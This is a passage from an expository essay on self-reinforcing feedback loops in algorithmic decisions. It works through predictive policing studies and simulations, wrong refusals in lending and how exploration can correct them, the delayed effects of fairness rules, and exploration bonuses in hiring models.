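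When crime differs, reports weaken the loop but do not remove it. Suppose the rate is 0.1 in A and 0.2 in B, so that A should get a third of the patrols. The split comes to rest when A's share of the new balls equals its share x of the urn:

x = (0.05 + 0.05x) / (0.25 − 0.05x).

The solution between 0 and 1 is x = 2 − √3, so A gets about 27 percent of the patrols. It would get 33 percent if the department used only reports and none if it used only finds. The officer's finds still exaggerate B's share, but calls keep coming in from A and prevent A's share from falling to zero.

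With the Oakland rates and the same equal weights, the urn settles at about 60 percent for the busiest area where the correct share is 56.7 percent, and at about 66 percent where it is 61.0 percent. Ensign and colleagues emphasize that an error remains, but these errors of three to five points are much smaller than the error of sending every patrol to one place. The urn model predicts a modest distortion for a department that relies mainly on victims' reports, as long as residents of all areas report crime equally readily.

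Residents' reports often don't reflect how much crime a district has. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues in which districts with little reporting got fewer predicted hotspots, regardless of their actual crime. The Bogotá study did not simulate patrols, so this bias can arise without a feedback loop. But policing may also affect reporting. The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found in a survey that some people do not report burglaries because they distrust the police or expect them to do nothing. According to FRA's *Bias in algorithms* (2022), people who thought the police had stopped them because of their ethnicity trusted the police less. If heavy patrols reduced trust and therefore reports, residents' calls would depend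 on where the software had sent officers. The calls would understate crime in the most heavily patrolled districts, while the crimes officers found themselves would overstate it.

### What happened when police used the software

Between November 2011 and January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department took part in a randomized trial. Each day, officers received a map with 20 squares to patrol when they had time. The map came from either PredPol's algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on algorithm days with arrests on analyst days. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.

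The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's. Total arrests in each division were about the same, or slightly lower on the algorithm's days. There were roughly twice as many arrests inside the marked squares when the algorithm chose them, but those squares also had more reported crime. The ratio of arrests to reported crimes was almost the same in the Southwest division, at 10.7 percent with the algorithm and 10.3 percent with the analyst. It was lower with the algorithm in North Hollywood, at 5.6 against 7.0 percent, and in Foothill, at 8.5 against 14.9 percent. Only the Foothill difference was statistically significant.

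The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, not arrests, so the doubled arrests did not directly feed a loop. Brantingham and colleagues argue that if such a system reinforces anything, it sends police back to places where residents call for help. They are more pessimistic about systems that use data on arrests, or on crimes that officers can choose to pursue or ignore.

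However, the trial was poorly suited to detecting a loop. The algorithm's days and the analyst's days alternated within the same division, so both methods drew on the same growing body of records. If patrols on one day had produced extra records, these could have influenced both methods' maps the next day. A trial designed to detect a loop would have to use the algorithm in some divisions for years and compare them with similar divisions that did not use it. The Los Angeles results also do not cover stops and searches that did not lead to an arrest, or show whether arrests under both methods were already biased.

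Jabri came closer to measuring the first step of the loop, the effect of patrols on recorded crime. She studied a large American jurisdiction that she agreed not to name, where PredPol marked the 24 riskiest squares in each district for every shift. In November 2019, the department added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes behind the predictions, which changed the squares that officers received. The software kept calculating the squares under the old formula in the background. Jabri could therefore compare squares the old formula picked before the change, which officers were told to patrol, with squares it picked afterward, which officers were not shown, while adjusting for recent crime.

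Serious violent and property crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 marked squares per shift, against an average of 9.3, and showed no sign of having moved to adjacent squares. Calls about gunshots rose by 0.5 to 0.6 per 1,000, against an average of about 0.5. Recorded traffic incidents rose by 0.8 per 1,000, against an average of 1.7, but the evidence for this was weak.

Patrols can therefore raise or lower the number of recorded crimes, depending on the type of crime. If a patrol prevents a robbery, the next prediction for that square is lower, which dampens the loop. Gunshot calls have the opposite effect, because patrols led to more of them and the department used them for prediction. If the department had also used traffic incidents, the result might have resembled O'Neil's loop, in which officers record minor offences because they happen to be there. Her argument is plausible for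 offences that officers discover themselves, but Jabri's results suggest the opposite for serious crimes with victims. A department could weaken the loop by leaving officer-discovered offences out of its data.

A dampening loop also makes prediction errors hard to detect. If officers patrol a marked square and no crime occurs, the department cannot tell whether they prevented a crime or the prediction was wrong, because its records look the same in both cases.

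A dampening loop can benefit some groups more than others. Jabri found that patrols reduced arrests of white people for serious violent crime, with no comparable reduction for Black people. The difference was statistically clear only when she included the surrounding squares.

Jabri's main comparison covers less than ten months, from May 2019 to the start of March 2020. In that time, PredPol's original list marked 1,924 different squares during the day shift. It marked almost half of them on fewer than six shifts and only about 6 percent on more than 100. The patrols evidently did not concentrate on a few blocks, as the urn model suggests they would. They might still have circulated among squares in the same neighbourhoods, and she had no data on where the officers went.

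### Simulating a whole city

Simulations can follow a loop for decades, but only with behaviour that the researchers specify. FRA simulated two districts with equal crime and no reports from residents, and initially gave one of them 80 percent of the patrols. When police divided patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the 80/20 split persisted, in line with the urn model. When they allocated patrols using naive Bayes, a simple machine learning method, the favoured district had all the patrols after about 40 weeks.

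Naive Bayes also sent all the patrols to one district, even when the two districts started out equal. Each district received them all in five of the ten runs. This took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one. The districts were identical, so the method had turned random fluctuations into a permanent difference. A department could therefore do worse than allocate patrols in proportion to past finds.

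Reports from residents usually reduced the problem, but not if reporting rates differed too much between districts. When residents of one district were more than twice as likely to report a crime as residents of the other, and true crime was almost equal, the district with less crime could end up with most of the patrols. The same could happen if its crimes were easier to see, such as street violence rather than fraud.

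FRA also simulated a city of 25 neighbourhoods, using an earthquake formula like PredPol's to predict crime and concentrating police on the five with the highest predictions. Even when the initial records matched the true crime rates exactly, after a year the predictions overstated crime in the top five and understated it elsewhere, so cleaning up the historical data would not have prevented the problem. FRA had some success with regularization, a mathematical restriction that keeps predictions from becoming extreme.

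These results depend on strong assumptions. FRA assumed that a police visit makes a crime five times as likely to be detected, and it let the computer allocate patrols with no human judgement. The simulations show how a loop could develop over many years if nobody intervened, but they don't measure how often departments let one develop.

Semsar and colleagues used crime records from Baltimore to compare three policing methods over 300 simulated days, starting on 1 January 2019. One was PredPol's. The other two represented ordinary hot-spot policing, in which a department maps the density of past crime. One of these used the last month of records, and the other used a year or more. Semsar and colleagues tested each method in eight scenarios, which combined 40 or 400 officers, reports from residents or none, and all crimes or only aggravated assaults. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50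 percent chance of detecting each crime there, two officers had a 75 percent chance, and so on.

The table gives the number of scenarios, out of eight, in which inequality showed a rising trend over the 300 days.

| Measure of inequality | PredPol | One-month crime map | Long-term crime map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police numbers across neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Police relative to crime, Black and White neighbourhoods | 6 | 4 | 6 |
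| Share of police, Black and White neighbourhoods | 4 | 2 | 2 |

On two of these measures, PredPol amplified inequality in more scenarios than the crime maps did, and on the third it tied with the long-term map. But its average inequality over the 300 days was lower in most scenarios, and it usually detected the largest proportion of crimes. A city that replaced PredPol with a simple crime map might therefore keep the loop, and its patrols might be more unequal for some time. Semsar and colleagues warn that the ranking could change in a longer simulation because PredPol's inequality generally grew faster.

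PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios when it used all crimes. This differs from the Oakland result, and suggests that researchers cannot predict which group a feedback loop will harm without looking at the city and the crimes in the data.

It also explains why the amplification came and went. In some scenarios, one group's neighbourhoods started with more police, but patrols were shifting towards the other group's. The gap shrank to zero and could then grow in the opposite direction. New reports from residents could also draw patrols away from an old hotspot for a while, before patrols concentrated in a new one. City officials who checked the figures during such a period might conclude that the bias was correcting itself.

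Semsar and colleagues had to treat recorded crimes as all the crimes in Baltimore, and they used the same probability of reporting for every neighbourhood. They also assumed that patrols do not prevent crime. Jabri estimated that patrols reduced serious crime in marked squares by nearly a third, so this assumption could make the simulated loop considerably stronger than a real one. A period of 300 days is also too short to show where the trend ends, though it is long enough to show that there is one.

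To follow a real loop over years, researchers would need a measure of crime that does not depend on patrols. Victim surveys ask randomly chosen people about crimes against them, including those they never reported. But Lum and Isaac found that these surveys offer little information about individual neighbourhoods, the level at which the software makes predictions. A city would have to pay for much larger surveys and repeat them in areas with and without the software. Even then, the surveys would miss offences without a direct victim, such as drug possession, where the case for a self-reinforcing loop is strongest.

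### Where police use these systems

Several American cities have given up predictive policing. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in the spring of 2020, after almost a decade. Santa Cruz, California, became the first US city to ban the technology that June, and Oakland's city council voted unanimously for a ban in January 2021.

Other police forces have continued to use predictive tools. Semsar and colleagues (2026) say Baltimore's police have used them since about 2018, and criticize the city for adopting them without first studying their long-term effects. FRA reported in 2022 that the Dutch police were using a system called CAS nationwide. It divides the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres and colours them by predicted risk. Police in Germany, Austria and Switzerland used Precobs, which predicts where burglars will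 strike again soon after a first break-in. Victims usually report burglaries, so the feedback loop should be weaker for Precobs than for a system that uses drug arrests. Outsiders can rarely check this, because most developers keep their methods secret and police forces disclose little about how they act on the predictions.

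## Why wrong refusals go uncorrected in lending

People can show that they repay a loan only after someone has given them one, so a lender that stops lending to a group of people gets no reports from them that would reveal a mistake. A police department that stops patrolling a district, by contrast, still gets calls from its residents.

### The same mistake in two directions

Suppose a lender earns 1 unit on every loan that a borrower repays and loses 4 units on every default. If a share p of borrowers repay, the average profit per loan is

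p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4,

which is zero when p is 0.8. The lender therefore approves a group only if it estimates the group's repayment rate at 80 percent or more. A group here means applicants whom the lender's model can't tell apart, such as people with similar incomes and equally short credit histories.

The lender estimates each group's repayment rate from its own past loans. In group A, 85 of 100 past borrowers repaid, but this was partly luck, and the true rate is 75 percent. In group B, 75 of 100 repaid, but the true rate is 85 percent. Both estimates are wrong by 10 percentage points.

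The lender approves group A. On average, 75 of the next 100 borrowers repay, which brings the record to 160 out of 200, or exactly 80 percent. After a few more loans, the estimate falls below the cutoff and the lender stops approving the group, which ends the mistake at a cost of about 25 units.

Group B gets no loans, so its record next year is still 75 out of 100 and the lender refuses it again. Another 100 loans would on average have brought this record to 160 out of 200 as well, and earned the lender about 25 units. Refusing the next 100 applicants from group B costs the lender as much as approving 100 from group A did, but only the loss on group A appears in its accounts.

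The same argument works with other numbers. Let s be the number of repaid loans, n the number of all past loans and c the cutoff, so that the lender's estimate of the repayment rate is s/n. If s/n is below c, the lender makes no loans, so s and n don't change and the estimate stays below c in every later round, whatever the true rate is. If s/n is above c but the true rate is below it, the lender keeps lending, and with enough loans s/n approaches the true rate and must fall below c at some point. A lender that learns only from its own loans and always follows its estimate will therefore eventually stop wrongly approving a whole group, but will never stop wrongly refusing one.

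### Why small groups suffer more

Group B's low estimate might come from a prejudiced loan officer or from outdated records, but chance alone can produce one. Suppose a group has a true repayment rate of 85 percent and the lender has made it 20 loans. The estimate falls below 80 percent if five or more borrowers default, when the lender should expect three. The probability of this is

Σ C(20, k) × 0.15ᵏ × 0.85²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.17, summed over k from 5 to 20.

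The probability is about 2 percent for a group with 200 past loans and about one in a billion for a group with 2,000. The lender applies the same rule to every group, and all these groups are equally creditworthy, but the small one has a 17 percent chance of starting on the wrong side of the cutoff.

An accurate early estimate doesn't protect a small group either. Suppose 17 of its first 20 borrowers repaid, so the estimate is exactly right, and the lender updates it after each loan. If the next two borrowers default, the record is 17 out of 22, or 77 percent, and the lender stops lending to the group for good. The lender stops when the group's lead over the cutoff, s − 0.8n, drops below zero. Each repayment adds 0.2 to the lead, and each default subtracts 0.8. A group with 17 repayments out of 20 has a lead of 1, while a group with 1,700 out of 2,000 has a lead of 100. The first group's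 lead has about a 39 percent chance of dropping below zero at some point, and the second's has practically none. Averaged over all possible outcomes of the first 20 loans, the chance that the lender eventually shuts the group out is about 45 percent. Real lenders revise their rules less often and still have loans outstanding when they stop, so their risk of making this mistake is lower.

Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, proved a similar result for models that use many features. Their model starts with a random sample of cases and then refits itself on the cases it accepts. One applicant in ten has the same profile, which has no features in common with anyone else's. If these applicants are good enough to accept, but only by a small margin, there is a fixed chance that the model's first estimate puts them below the cutoff. The model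 then gets no more outcomes for them, and the loss grows with every round. The margin at which this can happen is 1/√n′ times the typical random variation in outcomes, where n′ is the number of early cases with that profile. The multiplier is about 0.22 with 20 cases and 0.02 with 2,000. A profile with no shared features is the worst case, because otherwise a model can partly learn about one group from another.

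### How little a bank's own records show

Few lenders publish their records, but *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) uses data from Commonwealth Bank of Australia on 7,414 personal loan applications. The applicants were new to the bank and applied between July 2017 and July 2019. The bank funded 44.9 percent of the applications, and 2.0 percent of the funded loans defaulted within five months. That leaves about 3,300 loans with known outcomes to learn from, of which only about 67 defaulted.

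Applications from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7 percent of the total but 19.7 percent of those funded. The bank funded about 41 percent of them and 46 percent of the others. If borrowers from these regions defaulted at the average rate, the data would contain about 13 of their defaults. Their applications may have been riskier, and some applicants turned down the bank's terms, so the difference in funding does not show that the bank refused too many applicants from these regions. The bank's records could not show whether it did, because they contain no outcomes for the 55 percent of applications that were not funded.

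Coston and colleagues examined how misleading it is to check a model only on funded loans. For a correct answer to compare against, they fitted models to the bank's decisions and to defaults on its loans, and used these to simulate a decision and an outcome for each applicant. They then tested several credit models, first on all applicants and then only on those with simulated funding. Testing only on funded applicants understated the difference in predicted risk between disadvantaged and other regions for every method. It also overstated the accuracy of models trained only on funded applicants.

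To simulate outcomes, Coston and colleagues assumed that refused applicants would default as often as funded ones with the same recorded features, an assumption that favours the bank's method. Lenders make similar assumptions when they estimate missing outcomes, which they call reject inference. This can work if the bank has funded some applicants of every kind. If a group never gets loans, the bank has to apply a pattern from other groups, and it can't use its own data to check whether the pattern holds.

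### Thin credit files

Most lenders use credit scores as well as their own records. Credit bureaus compute these scores from a person's loans with many lenders. If one lender wrongly refuses somebody and another approves them, their repayments improve a record that both lenders can see. This weakens the argument about group B, but only for people who can borrow somewhere.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used the credit reports of 50 million anonymous consumers to compare how well a common US credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicts default for different mortgage applicants. For applicants whose mortgage application had failed, they looked at defaults on other debts, such as car loans. Among approved applicants, defaults on other debts were closely correlated with defaults on the mortgage.

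Blattner and Nelson's main measure, the AUC, is the chance that a score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid. It was 7 to 9 percent lower for minority and low-income applicants than for others. The gap barely shrank when they fitted a separate model for each group or used advanced machine learning with hundreds of features. About half of the gap came from differences in credit files. Disadvantaged applicants more often had thin files, with few loans or few years of history, and their past defaults and variety of accounts also differed. The other half appeared mainly among people with no recorded default, and they think some of it may reflect real differences in how predictable default is.

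An imprecise score can have the same effect on a good applicant as a low score. Suppose the average applicant in each of two groups has a 70 percent chance of repaying, and one applicant from each group has a file that suggests 85 percent. A sensible lender trusts the file only partly and moves its estimate back towards the group's average. If it gives the file a weight of 0.8, the estimate is 70 + 0.8 × 15 = 82 percent and the applicant gets the loan. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the random error in minority applicants' scores is 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. With that much more error, the weight for the minority applicant's file falls to about 0.45 and the estimate to 77 percent, so the lender refuses the loan. Imprecision can also help an applicant whose file looks worse than average, but not if the group's average is itself below the cutoff.

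In Blattner and Nelson's model of the mortgage market, making credit scores equally precise for all groups would remove up to half of the gap in approval rates. Almost half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders should have approved anyway on economic grounds. To estimate how risky barely approved borrowers are, Blattner and Nelson used the fact that US banks lend more freely just before regulators check how well they serve their local communities. Researchers on bail use differences between judges in a similar way.

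Blattner and Nelson suggest the name "credit score hysteresis" for the loop that these results imply, in which people with little access to credit end up with thin files, which then limit their access. They did not follow people through the loop, so the data show the thin files and the harm they cause, but not how many are thin because of earlier refusals. A young person or a recent immigrant can have a thin file without ever having been refused credit.

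### When a lender approved rejected applicants

A lender can test directly whether its refusals are wrong by reversing some of them at random. The economists Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman persuaded a large South African lender to do this. According to their 2008 paper, *Expanding Credit Access*, the company's managers already suspected that branch staff were too strict. The lender normally refused half of all new applicants, and about 20 percent of new borrowers defaulted.

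Loan officers first sorted the applications they had rejected into hopeless and marginal ones. For each marginal application, the officer's computer then displayed a randomly chosen message either to approve the loan or to reject it. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, the sample consisted of 787 applicants. Management had told the officers to follow these messages, but their pay depended on avoiding bad loans, and they made only 53 percent of the loans they were told to approve.

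The marginal loans were profitable, though much less so than the company's ordinary loans, so at least on average these refusals had been a mistake for the lender as well as for the applicants. The applicants who stayed rejected did not simply borrow elsewhere, so competition between lenders had not corrected the mistake. Six to twelve months later, the applicants selected by the computer were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes, and were less likely to have gone hungry. They also reported more stress. Karlan and Zinman found more depression as well, although a summary by J-PAL, a research centre on poverty, mentions fewer symptoms of depression among men.

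Other lenders can draw only limited conclusions from the experiment. The officers chose which of the favoured applicants got loans, so the results describe the most promising of the marginal cases. They don't cover applicants whom officers considered hopeless.

The third is the price of the loans. Borrowers paid 11.75 percent a month on the original balance for four months, or 47 percent of the loan in total, an annual rate of about 200 percent. If defaulters paid back nothing and the lender had no other costs, it would break even when 68 percent of borrowers repaid (100/147). The median interest rate in the Australian data was 13.9 percent a year. At that rate a lender earns much less from each good loan and needs a far higher repayment rate, so the same rejected applicants might have lost it money.

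The company merged into a bank before it could apply the results, so nobody knows whether it would have changed its rules. Karlan and Zinman's *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* describes a study of small-business loans in which a lender in Manila also accepted some marginal applicants at random.

### Lending in order to learn

The South African experiment was a form of exploration. Whether exploration is worthwhile depends on how many future applicants will benefit from what the lender learns. Suppose the lender in the first example estimates a repayment rate of 75 percent for several groups. The estimate is right for four out of five of them, and the true rate for the fifth is 85 percent. Testing a group with 100 loans loses 25 units if the estimate is right and earns 25 if the true rate is 85 percent, so the expected cost is 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 25 = 15 units. If the test reveals the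 true rate, each later applicant from the group brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 units, and the lender recovers the cost after 300 more applicants. That takes less than four months for a group with 1,000 applicants a year, but 15 years for a group with 20.

A careful lender may therefore leave a wrong refusal in place on purpose, and is more likely to do so for a small group. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) derives the best policy for a lender that knows only how many earlier applicants repaid. The lender should be lenient at first, even towards a group whose estimated repayment rate is below the cutoff, because early loans are the most informative. It should become stricter as its record grows. If it values future profits less than present ones, there is a point at which it should stop lending to the group permanently. If it cares only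 about its average profit over an unlimited future, it should never stop completely. Companies usually value future profits less, so their interest in profit will not correct every wrong refusal.

The simplest form of exploration gives every applicant below the threshold the same small chance of a loan, including those who are almost certain to default. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, propose bounded exploration, which adds a lower limit. The lender approves everyone above its threshold, approves applicants between the limit and the threshold with some probability, and refuses everyone below the limit.

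The lender sets the limit using its current estimate of how unqualified applicants' scores are distributed. It picks a reference point in that distribution and places the limit as many percentiles below it as the threshold is above it. If the threshold is at the 90th percentile and the reference point is at the 60th, the limit is at the 30th. Moving the reference point to the 50th percentile lowers the limit to the 10th, so the lender explores further below the threshold.

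After each batch of loans, the lender counts how many unqualified borrowers fell on each side of the reference point. If too many are on one side, its estimate was wrong, and it moves the reference point, the threshold and the limit accordingly. It makes a similar correction for qualified borrowers. As the estimates improve, it can explore less often.

Yang and colleagues prove that a lender that never explores ends up overestimating the scores of both qualified and unqualified applicants, and so sets its threshold too high. With either unlimited or bounded exploration, the lender's estimates eventually reach the true values. The proof for bounded exploration assumes that each distribution has a single peak and that the lender is wrong about only one number, such as the median. In simulations, the lender learned faster and made fewer mistakes in total with unlimited exploration, but bounded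 exploration did better when mistakes were weighted by the applicant's distance from the threshold. In a test with US census data on incomes, the estimate for high-earning non-white people did not reach the true value because there were only 1,080 of them. The estimate reached it after Yang and colleagues added artificial cases, so even a good method of exploration can run out of applicants in a small group.

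A lender can also reduce the cost by offering a smaller loan. Some people who would default on a large loan repay a small one, and the lender then wrongly records them as safe. In the simulations by Yang and colleagues, half of the unqualified borrowers repaid the smaller loan. The lender learned more slowly but lost less money overall.

Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, argue that banks will reject any scheme that produces large losses in one year, even if it pays off later. Their method limits the expected share of bad loans in each round and explores only within that limit. If a bank's limit is 10 percent and 5 percent of its ordinary borrowers default, it could use 50 of every 1,000 loans for exploration. Even if all 50 defaulted, adding the 47.5 defaults expected among the other 950 loans would give 97.5, which is below the limit of 100.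 On two public datasets, one on incomes and one on German borrowers, the method found more of the good applicants in every group at a small cost in revenue. They did not test it on a working lender. Jiang and colleagues instead give applicants a bonus if the prediction about them is uncertain.

These calculations mostly count the lender's costs. An applicant who gets an exploratory loan and defaults is left with a debt and a worse credit record, while the lender and later applicants benefit from what the lender learned. In South Africa, borrowers also paid for the experiment through the interest on their loans, and the lender did not tell them that the decision had been partly random.

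### When a loan makes the borrower worse off

A refused applicant loses an opportunity, but approval is not always better. Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a person's credit score and defaulting removes 150. A borrower who repays with probability p can expect a change of

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

points, which is positive only if p is above two-thirds. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, used a model of this kind to study what lending rules do to a group's average score.

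In this example, 20 of the 100 applicants each have a 90 percent chance of repaying, 30 have a 70 percent chance and 50 have a 50 percent chance. The table uses the same profits and losses as the first example, and refused applicants keep their scores.

| Who gets a loan | Change in the group's average score | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 safest applicants | +10.5 points | +10 units |
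| The 50 safest applicants | +12.75 points | −5 units |
| All 100 applicants | −6 points | −80 units |

In a group of 100, a lender that maximises profit approves only the first 20. Lending to the next 30 as well would be better for the group, but the lender would lose money. If more than 84 get loans, the group's average score falls below its original level.

Liu and colleagues examined two common fairness rules, one requiring equal approval rates in both groups and the other requiring equal rates only among people who would repay. They proved that either rule can raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. The risk of lowering it is greatest for a small group under the first rule. A lender gives up less profit by approving more people in the small group than by refusing more in the large one, so it may approve far too many people in the small group.

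By contrast, a lender that maximises profit never lowers a group's average score in this model. This follows from the assumption that a lender needs a higher repayment rate to profit than a borrower needs to benefit (80 percent versus two-thirds in the example). The assumption is reasonable for a bank that loses the whole loan in a default and otherwise earns modest interest. It can fail for expensive credit. A lender that charged enough interest to break even at a 60 percent repayment rate would profit from borrowers whose scores fall on average.

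The model also assumes that the lender's scores are accurate. Liu and colleagues show that if a lender underestimates a group, it approves too few of its members under any of the rules, and a fairness rule is then more likely to help. Wrong refusals and harmful approvals therefore need opposite remedies, and a lender that has never lent to a group can't tell which problem it has. This is a reason to explore just below the threshold. In the example, setting a lower limit at an estimated repayment rate of two-thirds would restrict the experiment to people who should benefit on average if the estimate is right, and benefit more if it is too low.

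The South African experiment provides some evidence on delayed harm. Between 15 and 27 months after it began, the applicants the computer had favoured were more likely to have a credit score, and their scores were no worse than the other applicants'. Karlan and Zinman take this as evidence against a debt trap. It also suggests that a single approval can start to build a credit history for someone who has little. But the officers had picked the safest of the marginal applicants, so the experiment did not test the generous lending that Liu and colleagues warn about.

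### Fairness over several rounds

Liu and colleagues modeled only one round of lending. Two 2026 papers extend their model to test whether a fairer policy still costs the lender money after borrowers' scores have changed.

*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) defines a fair policy as one that leaves the two groups' average scores close together. A lender that must achieve this in a single round can lose almost all of its profit, even when the groups were nearly identical at the start. Over many rounds the loss can be small, because the lender first approves people like the 30 applicants in the middle of the table, who are unprofitable now but whose scores should rise. A loan to someone with a 70 percent chance of repaying loses 0.5 units on average. If that person's chance later rises to 85 percent, each new loan earns 0.25 units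 on average, so two such loans offset the early loss.

This result depends on borrowers returning to the same lender. If they take their better scores to a competitor, the first lender has paid for an improvement that the competitor profits from. Jabbari and Wang also assume that a given score means the same chance of repayment in both groups, that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged, and that the lender knows how scores relate to repayment. The last assumption leaves out the problem of group B.

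Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, compare policies that are each optimal on past data for a different weighting of the lender's losses and fairness. They ask when a fairer policy also turns out better for the lender, once each policy has changed the population it is applied to.

The answer depends on applicants at the lender's break-even point, whose loans cost the lender nothing on average today. If getting the loan makes such a person a less costly customer next time than a refusal would, the lender gains by being slightly more generous. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that giving fairness too little weight is then worse for both sides, provided that fairness means improving the position of the worse-off group. If fairness means treating the groups equally, the lender may also have to refuse some good applicants from the better-off group,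 so the result holds only if its gains from the other group outweigh that loss. In tests with US credit-score data, policies that gave fairness a small weight were worse for both sides. But the researchers calculated the score changes with a formula adapted from Liu and colleagues rather than observing them in real borrowers.

Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that if a lender measures success by its mistakes instead of its profits, its results can improve because applicants' prospects get worse. Refusing someone who would have repaid last year but can't this year is no longer a mistake, so the error count falls. To notice this, the lender would have to track how the people it refused are doing, for example through later credit reports.

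## What hiring systems never learn about rejected applicants

Employers have no shared records, like those of the credit bureaus, that show how well rejected applicants did elsewhere. One of O'Neil's examples is Kyle Behm, who took time off from college for mental health treatment. According to 99% Invisible's *The Age of the Algorithm*, he then applied for a part-time job at a large supermarket chain, took a personality test and did not get an interview. If Behm became an excellent worker at another shop, the supermarket would probably never find out.

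O'Neil contrasts this with professional sport. A basketball team that passes on a future star will see him score for a rival, and it has good reason to find out what its model missed. *When Modeling Goes Bad*, a blog review of her book, points out that an employer learns little even about the people it hired, and only at infrequent performance reviews.

An employer will therefore correct a wrong rejection only if it can see how the person did elsewhere and gains something by looking. The supermarket can't see another shop's private opinion of Behm. Even if it could, it would gain little, because one good part-time worker is worth little to a chain that can easily fill the job.

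### Interviewing people in order to learn

Employers have more reason to check how well they screen applicants when hiring mistakes are expensive. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied a large American company that recruits consultants, financial analysts and data scientists. About 200 people applied for each opening. Recruiters chose about 5 percent of them for an interview without meeting them, and 90 percent of the interviews did not lead to a hire. Each interview took skilled employees away from other work.

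The data cover 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019. Li and colleagues used the first two years to build two screening models, then worked out which of the 39,947 later applicants each model would have chosen. Both models use facts such as education and work history to estimate the probability that the company would hire an applicant after an interview. The starting data contained outcomes for only the 2,617 people the company had interviewed.

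One model uses supervised learning, which means fitting a formula to past cases with known outcomes, and selects the applicants with the highest estimates. As far as Li and colleagues could tell, most commercial hiring software works this way. The other model adds an exploration bonus to each estimate, so that an applicant's score is

p̂ + 1.96 × √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)).

p̂ is the estimated probability of a hire, x lists the applicant's features and x̄ is the average of those features. V measures the total variation of the features in the training data, and it grows as cases accumulate. The bonus is therefore large for people with unusual features, about whom the data contain little information. The factor 1.96 comes from the 95 percent confidence interval, so the score is roughly the highest estimate consistent with the data.

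With a single yes-or-no feature, such as a theatre degree, the bonus for applicants who have it simplifies to 1.96 × √((1 − q)/m), where m is the number of people in the data with that feature and q is their share of the data. If 100 of 2,500 past interviewees had theatre degrees, the bonus is 0.19 for theatre graduates and about 0.01 for everyone else. A theatre graduate with an estimated 5 percent chance of being hired scores 0.24, ahead of an applicant without a theatre degree whose estimated chance is 15 percent and who scores 0.16. After 400 more interviews with theatre graduates, their bonus falls to 0.08. If the theatre graduate's estimate is still 5 percent, they score 0.13 and rank behind the other applicant, who scores 0.17.

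Li and colleagues compared both models with the recruiters' actual choices and had each method select the same number of people. After every 100 applicants, they added the new outcomes to the data and refitted the models.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Interviews leading to a hire |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% |
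| Supervised learning with exploration bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring model chose Black and Hispanic applicants at well above their 13 percent share of the pool. The model gave them slightly larger bonuses on average, partly because their groups were small and partly because other features associated with race were also rare. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the model still selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did. Both models also chose more women than the recruiters did.

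### Estimating the result of an interview that never happened

The company knew applicants' race and ethnicity whether or not it interviewed them, so the middle column of the table is a simple count. The last column is harder to fill in because recruiters had turned down many of the people the models would have chosen. Li and colleagues handled this in three ways.

The researchers first looked at applicants who had been interviewed. They ranked them with the exploring model and with a second model built to imitate the recruiters' preferences, then took the top half of each ranking. Of the applicants whom only the exploring model put in the top half, 16.6 percent got the job, compared with 6.3 percent of those whom only the imitation model put there. But this test leaves out everyone the recruiters rejected without an interview, and the recruiters might have been good at spotting hopeless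 cases.

The figures in the table come from a method that covers all applicants. If recruiters interviewed 1 in 20 applicants of a certain kind, each interviewee counts 20 times, to stand in for the 19 others. This works only if the interviewees were typical of applicants with the same recorded features. Lenders rely on the same assumption when they guess how refused applicants would have repaid. The assumption is more plausible here because the recruiters saw little that the researchers did not. They did see some extra details, such as which university an applicant had attended, when the researchers had only its ranking.

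Li and colleagues also tested that assumption. The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. If recruiters could detect faults that the data did not show, the strict ones should have ended up with better interviewees, but they did not. Among applicants who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter, those with high scores from either model were more likely to get the job than those with low scores.

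The comparison with recruiters makes any reasonable model look good, because the recruiters' preferences had almost no relation to who eventually got hired. A fairer test of exploration compares the two models, and the one with the exploration bonus produced about 5 fewer hires per 100 interviews than the one without it. The gap might be smaller in real use. Li and colleagues could add an outcome to the data only if the recruiters had also interviewed that person, so the exploring model learned more slowly than it would have if the company had followed its choices. They also found that exploration helped a model keep up with simulated changes in applicant quality. They found no reports of companies using such a method, so its results in a working hiring department are unknown.

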